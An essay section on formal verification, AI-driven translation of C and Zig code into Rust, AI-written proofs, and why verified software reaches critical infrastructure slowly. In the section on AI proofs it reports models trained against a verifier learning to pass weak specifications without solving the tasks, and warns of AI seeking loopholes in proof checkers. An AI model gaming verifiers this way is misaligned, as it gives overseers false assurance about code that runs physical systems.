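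A company that verifies its own software proves only the code it is about to ship, so the time from proof to use is close to zero. This makes adoption look faster than it is, because most of the lag comes before the proof. Verified encryption code was good enough for Firefox in 2017, but the first verified Rust code from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, reached preview builds of Windows nine years later.

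### What the surveys of practitioners found

Studies have asked people who know formal methods why others don't use them. Davis and co-authors (2013) interviewed 31 people in US aerospace, who named education, tools and the working environment in industry among the main barriers. Garavel and co-authors surveyed 130 experts in 2020, and roughly seven in ten blamed engineers' lack of training. The same year, Gleirscher and Marmsoler published a survey of 216 professionals in Europe and North America. Respondents found formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but rated them hard to use and worried about whether they would scale.

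The most detailed account is Brugger, Denis and Müller's *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025). They interviewed 30 people at 17 institutions and analyzed 29 of the interviews.

| Point raised | Interviewees (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification is worthwhile mainly for critical software | 22 |
| It takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Results are hard to explain to non-experts | 15 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain as code changes | 12 |
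| It works only where requirements are well defined | 11 |
| Cost against benefit is a barrier | 10 |

One interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". Another said engineering teams had refused automatically generated code because it looked horrible, which supports Everest's decision to put so much effort into how its C looks.

Everest's proofs need ongoing maintenance. The project uses an automatic solver to fill in some 600,000 small proof steps, and renaming a variable can make the solver fail on a step it previously proved. If one step in 100,000 failed this way, about six would break in every build. It took the team a great deal of work to keep the rate below that. They also stayed on a 2019 version of the solver until 2024, and they once took nearly a year to update the encryption library to work with the current version of their own proof language.

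Maintenance should be less of a problem for industrial equipment, because its software rarely changes. Four of the interviewees said verification suits stable code. Clear requirements are harder to get, since an old controller often has no specification beyond its existing behavior.

All four samples lean toward people who already use or study these methods. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 17 help develop tools they use, 14 are students and only nine work in industry, although most of the interviews covered industrial projects. The three researchers acknowledge that this may make the answers too favorable. It probably also skews the list of barriers toward problems proof engineers face, such as slow tools and awkward specifications. A plant manager who has never considered a verified controller would give other reasons, but none of the studies was designed to include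 plant managers.

### Errors in a verified library

Cryspen, whose co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan worked on HACL*, develops a newer library called libcrux. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of computer. Some Arm processors have an instruction that speeds up SHA-3. For processors without it, libcrux used a hand-written fallback, which nobody had verified and which passed its arguments incorrectly. The fallback produced wrong hashes, which corrupted everything computed from them. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) rated the flaw as high severity, and Cryspen fixed it in the next version.

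The following February, Nadim Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, complained in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) that Cryspen had not publicly announced the fault. The firm also listed further errors in libcrux and a related library. One was a message counter that could silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would break the encryption. These were ordinary programming mistakes in code that the proofs didn't cover.

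Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, took the blame for the fallback, saying he had tested only on modern machines that never ran it. He stressed that libcrux was a pre-release library and that no one had yet found a bug in its verified code. The record of HACL* supports his general point. In nine years of use, most of its bugs were in the about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different machines, rather than in the 135,000 lines generated from proved code. But the specification was wrong twice, and the team had to change both the code and the proofs.

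His critic responded with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which describes two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof. The first is easy to follow. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 by rounding them, and later expands them again. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2 before dividing. Expansion divides by 2ᵈ, so the standard defines it as

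⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664, which is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. In both cases, the Rust code that people run was correct.

In these two cases, trying to finish the proof would have exposed the mistake, because correct code doesn't match a wrong specification and the proof would have failed. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that a finished proof would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. The mistake went unnoticed because the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, although Cryspen's documentation listed the modules as verified. The build system also accepted, without checking it, the false proof that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in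 one bit.

A few days later Symbolic Software (2026) reported two places where the running ML-DSA code departed from the standard, and Cryspen fixed both in March. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in all, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. He found the same kinds of error in Amazon's verified library but says Amazon manages them differently, through documentation, automatic checking of proofs and clear statements of scope.

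Neither Kobeissi nor Cryspen is neutral. Kobeissi's firm sells audits and released a rival to one of Cryspen's libraries in May 2026, though he once worked on Everest and built part of its parser generator. Cryspen now promises security advisories for every release that fixes bugs, and it credited Kobeissi with reporting two of the errors. No published evidence shows libcrux code breaking a property that a checker had actually proved.

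But Firefox adopted post-quantum code from libcrux while libcrux's developers were still finishing the proofs, and a buyer who reads "formally verified" can't easily tell which parts the proofs cover. The fallback flaw would worry an infrastructure operator most, because it appeared only on hardware that the developers hadn't tested. Cryspen tests libcrux on a few mainstream platforms, but industrial controllers often run on older or rarer processors. A plant that installs a verified library on such a machine still has to test it there and needs a way to update it.

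## How much of the delay AI tools have removed

AI has shortened the production stage far more than any other part of the delay. In 2026 engineers used it to translate a program of more than half a million lines into Rust in 11 days, and one specialist directed AI agents through machine-checked proofs for a small compiler, a small operating system and part of a chip. None of these projects replaced software that runs physical equipment, and some were much better checked than others.

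### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that, like C, requires programmers to free memory themselves. They kept finding crashes and memory leaks, even though they fuzzed the program around the clock and ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every change. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a rewrite would take about a year for three engineers who knew the code, and he had ruled it out.

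*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code between May 3 and May 14. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, and Sumner used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he has an interest in the result. He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Claude then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, information that Rust requires and Zig code leaves unstated. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. One copy translated each file, and two others checked the translation for errors.

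No person could carefully read a million new lines in 11 days, so Sumner relied on these AI reviews and on Bun's existing tests. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged against the Rust version. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. He merged the new code after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests really ran. He mostly watched the agents and changed their instructions. When the agents began writing long comments to excuse workarounds, he told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

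Sumner counts 19 regressions, things that used to work and stopped, and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its parentheses, but release builds of Rust programs leave out `debug_assert!` and any code inside it. The compiler can't detect this kind of mistake because the resulting program is still memory-safe.

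The new Bun is only partly verified. About 4 percent of its Rust lines are in unsafe blocks, and it still contains large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine. Before the merge, the reviewing copies caught an error at the boundary between Rust and C. The Rust code passed memory to a C library that would release it later, but Rust also released it immediately, so it would have been released twice. The compiler had accepted the code because it can't check what the C library does.

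The Rust rewrite of Bun was in wide use within 11 weeks of the first file being translated. On July 19, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Bun had not yet put the Rust code into a regular release of its own. One company owned the code, the product that shipped it and the AI that wrote it, and no regulator had to approve the change.

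### Translating C without good tests

Old C programs rarely come with tests as thorough as Bun's. DARPA's TRACTOR program is paying six teams to automate the translation of C into Rust. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, the program's manager, Wallach, dates his original idea to December 2022 and the program's start to June 2025, two and a half years later.

Wallach thinks showing that a translation is equivalent to the original is harder than producing the translation. One of his examples is a tiny C program that greets the user by a name typed on the command line and crashes if the user types none. A Rust version could crash in the same way or print a greeting with a blank name. The right behavior depends on what the program's users expect, and perhaps nobody has written that down. Wallach says TRACTOR must eventually persuade a team to abandon its old C code, which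 "requires evidence".

The latest published results come from Intel, where Arvinte and Cornelius (2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*) tested their C-to-Rust translator on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had chosen the projects for their awkward handling of memory. A project counts as a success only if the Rust version passes all its tests.

| Model | Projects passed at first attempt | Projects passed with test feedback |
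|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

Intel's larger trial is more informative about real software. The translator converted about 112,000 lines of C, a command-line program built on the version-control library libgit2. The researchers withheld its tests to see whether a person could repair the result cheaply. The Rust version compiled and contained no unsafe code, but the `git blame` command crashed at once. Some file-system functions were empty placeholders, and one comparison checked the addresses of two items instead of their contents. A developer working with an AI assistant fixed these faults in about eight hours for $6.50. Afterwards the official benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on one large repository. These results are encouraging, but they test only a small part of the program.

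AI can also write the missing tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. The tests exercised a median of 91 percent of the code's branches, and the translator did as well with them as with expert-written tests. But these tests treat the old program's behavior as correct, so they preserve its mistakes.

The AI use needed to translate code now costs very little. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Sumner's AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, and Intel's first pass over libgit2 cost about 2 cents a line. These figures leave out people's time, and Intel's first pass produced a program that didn't yet work. Intel offers its tool for experimental use and lists low-level firmware, the kind of code inside many controllers, as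 an open challenge. For much of operational technology, then, the first stage of the delay, the wait for a tool that works, isn't over.

### Comparing the old program with the new one

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. The team checked the result with differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to the old and new programs and compares their outputs. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new library was compatible with the original and as fast, though people still had to oversee the AI's translations. InfoQ's summary doesn't mention whether any Google product now uses the new library.

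*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes the same technique more fully. With AI helping at every step, Natalie Klaus and her colleagues at Runtime Verification rewrote in Rust the part of Linux that reads the description a USB camera sends when plugged in. Attackers had used a memory error in this parser to help unlock phones. After they corrected one porting mistake, the two versions gave the same results on all 54,019 generated inputs, which covered 93 percent of the paths through the code.

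Both versions were wrong, however. The parser calculates the size of a video frame by multiplying bits per pixel by width by height and dividing by 8, but it stores the product in 32 bits, so any product of 2³² or more wraps around. A camera that claimed 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 would give

32 × 16,384 × 8,192 = 2³²,

which wraps to zero, so the driver would record a frame of no size at all. Klaus found no way to corrupt memory with this, but it can make some kernels fail. Differential fuzzing can't reveal an error that both programs share, and a faithful translation is likely to share most of the old program's logic errors.

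Her team also got a false alarm because it had compiled the old C without a compiler option that the Linux kernel uses, which changes how overflow behaves. The vendor of a twenty-year-old controller may have lost the compiler settings, or even the compiler. An engineer would then have to compare the new program with the machine itself.

### Proofs that AI now writes

Runtime Verification, the company that analyzed Android's Binder driver, published its method for proving Rust code correct in May 2026. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe four steps:

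1. A tool translates the Rust into Lean.
2. An engineer writes the specification, or borrows it from a library of mathematical definitions.
3. People and AI provers write the proof.
4. Lean's core checker, called the kernel, checks every step.

The team applied the method to eight pieces of cryptographic code. AI finished the proofs of two theorems about one of them, a function that computes how far to shrink a problem in each round of a calculation. One theorem is that the function's result never exceeds a set maximum. This was easy to prove because the function ends by returning the smaller of two numbers, one of which is that maximum. People still chose the mathematical abstractions, wrote the specifications and found the loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. The method doesn't cover unsafe Rust, which drivers and controllers need to communicate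 with hardware.

Three months later the same company used AI provers on the camera parser, which counts the items in the camera's description to decide how much memory to reserve and then fills that memory. When Klaus wrote about the work, her team had proved that the count is never too low, which rules out the mistake behind the phone attacks, but had not yet proved that the parser never halts on valid input. An AI prover also found a counterexample to a lemma that the engineers had thought obviously true. Finding a way to reason about loops took the most effort, and the engineers can reuse that method on the next parser.

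The most direct test of AI proofs on infrastructure code is *High Voltage*, a project by Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. with funding from the research organization RAND. It aims to verify about 1,200 lines of the WireGuard code in Linux, the part that lets two computers agree on keys. Private 5G networks and industrial control systems use WireGuard. Galois is using established tools for C, and Math, Inc. is using Lean. If they fail, they plan to publish what stopped them. In late August 2026 the project's page still described the attempt in the future tense and gave no outcome.

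*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey 2026) reports the fastest work. In five weeks, working mostly evenings and weekends, Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a small group of AI agents that produced a processor design, a verified compiler and a small operating system. The compiler and operating system together contain about 16,000 lines of Lean. Hickey reviewed none of the proofs and spent his time on design decisions and the statements to prove. The processor is much less thoroughly verified than the software. In the design he first submitted, only 32 percent of the storage elements came from code that Lean had checked. He also started from nothing, so he could write each specification before the code. Hickey argues that a specification written afterwards merely describes what the code does, and legacy software often has no other kind.

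### What the lean-zip proofs left out

The proofs of lean-zip, the AI-written version of zlib, cover compression and decompression. In a test described on kirancodes.me, Claude fuzzed the library without being told that the code had been verified, and both bugs it found were outside the proofs.

The first was in the archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and has no theorems. The header of a 156-byte file can give a size of several exabytes. The parser tries to reserve that much memory without checking the size, and the program crashes. The ordinary unzip tool first compares the stated size with the file's real size. Nobody had specified how the parser should handle a false size, so there was nothing for a proof to check.

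The second was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but it calculates this sum in 64 bits. If a file makes the program request 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then copies in the whole file. Lean (2026) released a fix on April 14, and oversized requests now cause an error. Anyone who has shipped a program with the old runtime has to rebuild the program.

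Lean's kernel is a more fundamental part of the trusted base. Klaus and colleagues argue that AI can't make their proofs unsound because the kernel rechecks everything, but this holds only while the kernel itself is sound. Openwall (2026) carried a security notice about a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, published on July 25. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it, so a second checker gives less protection than it seems to. Someone writing a valid proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. The danger comes mainly from people who want a false certificate or from an AI that has learned to look for loopholes.

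*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, shows how this happens with specifications. Tan rewarded small open models for code that a verifier accepted, and their score rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Much of the gain came from the models learning to satisfy weak specifications without solving the problem. After he removed the tasks with weak specifications, a new training run raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

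### What a proof of a large program would cost

In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the author estimates the proof effort for larger programs by scaling up from seL4, which has about 10,000 lines and took 20 person-years. If effort grows with the square of the program's length, then n lines take

E = 20 × (n / 10,000)² / s

person-years, where s is the factor by which AI speeds up the work. For 100,000 lines, the squared term is 100, so the proof takes 2,000 person-years unaided and 200 with a tenfold speed-up. If effort grows in proportion to length, the same program takes 200 person-years unaided and 20 with AI.

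| Program | Lines | Square, unaided | Square, tenfold speed-up | Linear, unaided | Linear, tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 61 | 110 | 11 |
| Invented example | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 | 312 | 31 |

The choice between the square rule and the linear rule changes the estimate as much as a tenfold AI speed-up does. Under the square rule, 200 person-years of work (40 people for five years) is enough for about 32,000 lines unaided and 100,000 with the speed-up. Under the linear rule, it is enough for 100,000 lines unaided and a million with the speed-up.

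The evidence for the square in the formula is thin. It relies on combining two findings, that proofs lengthen with the square of the specification's size and that, for parts of seL4, specifications grow roughly in proportion to the code. The formula's scale comes from one project, seL4, whose developers thought they could repeat it in eight person-years. The formula also leaves out the work of writing the specification, which may be the larger part of the total for old software.

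Whether effort grows with the square of a program's length probably depends on how well the program divides into parts. If engineers can split 100,000 lines into ten parts and prove each one separately, they need 10 × 20 = 200 person-years, so effort grows linearly. A kernel is hard to split because its parts share so much data, but cryptographic libraries are easier. Project Everest planned for 25 people over five years, or 125 person-years, and its encryption library now has 135,000 lines generated from proved code. A library of that length would take 3,645 person-years under the square rule and 270 under the linear rule. The comparison favors the linear rule because generated C is long for the work that went into it, but the square rule's estimate is nearly 30 times the planned effort.

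High Voltage, at 1,200 lines, is too small to settle the question. The square rule predicts that it would take only 0.3 person-years of unaided work, and the linear rule predicts 2.4, so a quick success there would be compatible with very slow progress on large programs.

The cyber resilience essay put the most plausible speed-up over the next few years at three to ten times. Competition mathematics suggested a factor of 100, but studies of working programmers ranged from a 56 percent gain to a 19 percent loss. Some results from 2026 are well above the essay's range. Sumner guessed that translating Bun without AI would have taken three person-years. If he is right, he did it in about a seventieth of that working time, not counting later fixes and security reviews. Hickey's agents wrote lines of Lean about 17 times as fast as seL4's team wrote lines of proof, although lines in different systems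 aren't really comparable and Hickey's include programs as well as proofs.

Proofs about existing software have gone less well. Tan built a system that breaks a proof into smaller goals and tries them separately. It solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve, but his preliminary results were weak on a benchmark taken from a real cryptographic library. Stronger models would probably do better. But if specifications and invariants make up a fifth of the effort and AI can't help with them, the total speed-up can't exceed a factor of five, however fast AI writes the rest. A tenfold speed-up is therefore a reasonable estimate for well-specified components but an optimistic one for a legacy controller.

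### Why faster production leaves most of the delay

An invented example shows how much of the total delay this removes. Suppose that for some kind of industrial equipment it takes one year to get a working tool, five to produce a verified replacement, two for its maintainers to accept it, three to certify it and five to install it. AI then cuts the time to produce the replacement from five years to 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

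| Stage | Without AI | AI speeds up production | AI also halves acceptance | AI doubles acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Production | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Acceptance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Certification | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total (years) | 16 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

AI tools have made production fifty times faster but shortened the total delay by only 31 percent. Making production instant would save another five weeks. The coverage formula assumes here that half of all systems have the replacement at the end of the total delay, and that coverage takes ten years to climb from 10 to 90 percent. Under those assumptions, a two-year head start gives 0.2 percent coverage without AI tools and about 2 percent with them.

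A product like Bun needs no certification, its owner accepts its own code, and installation might take 0.2 years. If the first two stages take as long as they do for the industrial equipment in the example, AI cuts the total from 6.2 years to 1.3. AI removes about four-fifths of the delay for software that its maker owns and can update remotely, but less than a third for the industrial equipment.

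### Whether AI shortens acceptance or lengthens it

AI can do some of the work that makes a replacement acceptable, such as matching the old library's interface, the exact list of functions it offers. Intel's translator writes a wrapper for each Rust function so that C programs can still call it, and rejects any wrapper whose declared interface differs from the original by even a single byte. The wrappers usually need unsafe code, but a vendor with old C programs would have to keep them because removing them breaks compatibility.

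Proofs could also reduce what a reviewer has to read, if the reviewer trusts the proof checker. The specification of Azure's message parsers, for example, is a sixth as long as the generated C. Hickey's agents also restate each specification in simpler terms, with a proof that the original implies the simpler version. Somebody still has to decide whether the specification is the right one. Tan's results suggest that if a maintainer lets the same AI write both the specification and the proof, the proof may be valid but guarantee very little.

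Maintenance has improved less, as far as anyone has measured. Klaus and colleagues found that their tools kept requiring different versions of Lean, and they sometimes had to rewrite a function more simply before the tools could translate it. AI can repair broken proofs, but a maintainer who doesn't understand the proofs would need AI for every change.

The same tools could also swamp reviewers with submissions. When Klaus offered the Linux maintainers a fix for the camera parser's frame-size error, she learned that somebody else had reported the error ten days earlier with a better patch. She withdrew hers, reviewed the other one and found a case it missed. One of the driver's contributors then asked her to take on a series of three patches. The exchange went well, but fixing one calculation in the existing C took several people's attention, and no maintainer had yet considered replacing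 the parser with the Rust version.

Suppose maintainers receive three proposed replacements a month and can review four, so they keep up. AI then raises the number of proposals to eight a month and helps the maintainers review six. Each review is faster, but a backlog grows by two proposals a month. After a year, 24 are waiting, which is four months' work. Linux's maintainers already face a similar surge in bug reports.

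Maintainers can stay out of this race by accepting replacements only from people who promise to maintain them, as Kroah-Hartman advises for Linux. That protects their time, but easily produced translations are then of little use until somebody takes responsibility for them. Anthropic could avoid this wait with Bun because it owned the code.

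## Why installation is slow in critical infrastructure

After a maintainer accepts a verified replacement, a manufacturer and an operator still have to act before it protects anything physical. For example, the replacement might be a memory-safe version of the TCP/IP stack, the network communication software, in a controller that runs the pumps at a waterworks. The manufacturer has to build the new stack into the controller's firmware, test the whole product and, in some industries, get it certified. The waterworks then has to stop the pumps long enough to install the firmware, or buy a new controller.

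### From the library to the pump

Manufacturers can do their part of an update quickly in an emergency. On October 21, 2026, the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, fixed a memory error in Brotli, a compression library that comes with it. By mid-November, about three weeks later, Siemens had an update for Desigo CC, its building-management software, according to NewsBreak's *Siemens Updates Desigo, Gridscale*. The fix was small and didn't change what the library does. A verified replacement changes far more code, so it would take at least three weeks.

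The operator then has to find a time to install it. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes on industrial systems, advises engineers to start with less critical systems and to patch only during planned outages, after a full backup and with written steps for undoing the change. The tests afterwards include checking that the controller starts, its logic runs as expected, alarms still appear and the standby unit still takes over.

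Suppose outages come every T months and planners close the list of work F months before each one. An update that becomes ready at a random moment waits T/2 months on average for the next list to close, and F more for the outage, so

average wait = T/2 + F.

US nuclear reactors stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months. If a reactor refuels every 18 months and the list of work for each outage closes six months ahead (an invented figure), new software that must be installed during an outage waits 15 months on average, more than half of a two-year head start. A waterworks with spare pumps can install it much sooner by updating one controller at a time.

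Some controllers can't run the new firmware at all, because they have too little memory or a processor that modern compilers don't support. Their operators get the verified stack only when they buy new equipment, and they typically keep such equipment for 10 to 30 years. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, says many were built 20 or 30 years ago and that firmware updates for them may be sparse or unavailable. If the ages of the controllers are spread evenly over a service life of L years, and every new one comes with the verified stack, coverage after t years is

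C(t) = t / L.

| Service life | Coverage after 2 years | Coverage after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 40% |
| 20 years | 10% | 20% |
| 30 years | 7% | 13% |

Unlike the S-shaped curve, this curve has no period of fast adoption in the middle. It also overstates how fast installation would go, because manufacturers would need time to put the new stack into the controllers they sell.

Forescout, which sells security for connected devices, has compared how much outdated software different sectors run. Its figures give some idea of which sectors fall behind, though they don't measure patching times. Help Net Security's *The devices winning the race to get hacked in 2026* (2026) puts legacy versions of Windows at 39 percent in retail, 35 percent in healthcare and 29 percent in financial services. These shares rose when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, so a sector can fall behind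 without any change to its machines. Some industrial systems still run Windows NT, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2004, according to Smart Industry's *‘Legacy’ cyber risk*. The article adds that companies usually do the testing an upgrade needs for new functions, not for security fixes.

The number of fixes is also growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs* (2026) reports that Forescout counted 508 security advisories for industrial control systems in 2025, covering 2,155 flaws. In 2011 there were 67 advisories covering 103 flaws. No plant has all the affected products, but a plant that stops once a year has to install all the fixes that apply to it at once.

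### What DO-178C requires when software changes

Equipment that keeps people alive often needs a regulator's approval, though an ordinary pump controller usually does not. The assessor wants evidence about the particular version of the software that will run. For example, the standard for software on civil aircraft, DO-178C, has a supplement, DO-333, that sets out when a proof counts as evidence. RTCA, a US standards body, published both in 2011.

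DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. The maker has to meet 71 objectives for Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, and 26 for Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. The maker writes high-level requirements for what the software must do, breaks them down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and tests the code against both.

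The maker must also show that the tests exercised enough of the code. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a relief valve if the pressure is high and either the temperature is high or the pilot has pressed a button. The three conditions can combine in 2³ = 8 ways, but four well-chosen tests are enough. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations and needs at least n + 1 tests. With ten conditions, that minimum is 11 of the 1,024 combinations, while a proof would cover all of them.

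Under DO-333, a maker can use a proof in place of many tests and reviews. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, the method must never report a property as true when it might be false, and the maker must justify every assumption.

| Evidence | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements, design and code | Largely |
| Tests of each small part against its low-level requirements | Yes |
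| Measurement of how much code the tests exercised | Yes, with other checks in its place |
| Tests of the finished program on the aircraft's own computer | Not entirely |
| Analysis of what a change affects | No |

Instead of measuring coverage, the maker has to show that the proofs cover every requirement, that data flows only where the designers intended, and that the program contains no leftover code. The requirements must also define the right output for every possible input. The theorem about the AI-written zlib would fail this last check because it doesn't define what happens to a file that no genuine compressor made.

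Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380 before the supplement existed, so assessors do accept this kind of evidence. But if a proof is about the source code, the maker must also show that the compiler preserved the proved property. A proof tool that replaces tests needs its own qualification, and the recent bugs in Lean's kernel suggest that assessors would be right to insist on this.

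When the software changes, the maker identifies which requirements, code, timing and memory use the change affects and verifies them again. If a new compiler or compiler settings produce different machine code, results from testing the old machine code no longer count. If the processor changes, the maker has to repeat the tests that run the software on the hardware. Translating C to Rust always requires a new compiler. The maker could keep the high-level requirements and the tests written for them, but would have to rerun those tests and redo most of the evidence about the code.

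Safety controllers in industrial plants mostly follow another standard, IEC 61508, which also requires an impact analysis and new verification when software changes. A proof can therefore remove much of the unit testing, but the hardware tests, the judgment about requirements and the change analysis remain. De Moura hopes that qualification could shrink from years to weeks, which is more plausible for a second update to software with finished proofs than for the first replacement of an old component. Assessors would also have to learn to read the new evidence.

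### Devices with no vendor left

A fix to a software library can't reach a pump through the pump's manufacturer if that manufacturer no longer exists. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes a Forescout study that found such a case. Forescout's researchers used generally available Claude models and existing security tools to search for flaws, on a small budget, in 10 TCP/IP stacks used in industrial equipment, medical devices and network hardware.

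The researchers wrote 32 scanning rules based on flaws from their earlier investigations. Scanners used the rules to flag suspicious code, and AI agents judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit it. The system then tried to run the software and trigger the fault, with people stepping in where needed. It produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates, and the researchers confirmed 99 of these as real flaws. Sixty-six were new, and the researchers rated 52 percent of the new ones as high or critical severity.

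The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80. The AI models cost $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or $18 to $35 for each new flaw. Forescout compares the 90 hours with about nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because seven of the ten stacks had been in earlier studies, the scanning rules came from past investigations, and the 90 hours exclude the time spent building the system. But an attacker could also learn from published flaws, so the low price is still worrying.

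The system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws that the researchers used for comparison. Ecologists estimate fish populations from a similar overlap between two catches. If the old flaws and the AI's findings were independent samples, the total would be

99 × 82 / 33 = 246.

People and AI together have found 148 of these flaws, which would leave about 98 undiscovered if the two samples were independent. They aren't really independent, since the AI was best at finding memory errors in code that handles network traffic and weak on logic errors. If people and AI tend to find the same easy flaws, more than 98 remain.

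Forescout reported 54 of the new flaws to developers, and several projects have issued fixes. Siemens found that the flaws affected building controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON lines. One investigation also involved the firmware of a discontinued wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business. The firmware had seven more flaws, including administrator credentials that nobody can change. No company is left to patch the firmware or build a verified TCP/IP stack into it, so such a stack wouldn't help the access point's owner.

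A vendor that is still in business may also refuse to fix its product. In 2018 the security firm Bitdefender described two flaws in a serial-to-IP converter from Lantech, one of them a buffer overflow. Lantech didn't issue a patch and ended support, according to Computer Weekly's *Seriell-zu-IP-Konverter als Sicherheitsrisiko für IT und OT*. These converters connect machines that are 20 or 30 years old to modern networks. Substations use them to pass on readings from protective relays, and water-treatment plants use them for pump commands.

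### How fast operators patched PHP

In October 2026, operators had an unusually strong reason to hurry. PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and its interpreter, the program that runs PHP code, is written in C and had two memory errors. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either error to run code on a server without logging in.

For one PHP flaw, the delay started well before the patch. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an audit. Nobody had a working attack, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing many outside developers to change their extensions. The security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The foundation calls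 the delay "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The team then took 71 days to release a fix.

Word of the flaws leaked on October 20, a day before the release, and some operators protected themselves by disconnecting. Dutch and Finnish agencies took sites offline before the fix was out, according to *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the Dutch digital identity service and the Paris police website also went offline. These institutions acted within a day, but a water company can't stop supplying water while it waits for a patch.

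The security company Censys measured how quickly everyone else updated. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that updates peaked at about 4.3 million services a day on October 22 and 23, then fell sharply. Five days after the release, 9.9 million (23 percent) of the 42.3 million vulnerable services Censys had seen were running a fixed version, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Only 346,000 had updated in the previous 24 hours. Four weeks after the release, more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

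| PHP version | Services on a fixed release after five days |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | nearly 75% |
| 8.4 | about 64% |
| 8.2 and 8.3 | just under half |
| 8.1 and older | no official release |

Owners of newer PHP versions updated much faster. About 24 million vulnerable services ran version 8.1 or older, for which PHP's developers provided at most source code that owners had to build in themselves. Owners of the other 8.8 million vulnerable services could have installed a finished update. Most of the shortfall therefore came from old software that needs a larger migration, as most industrial equipment does.

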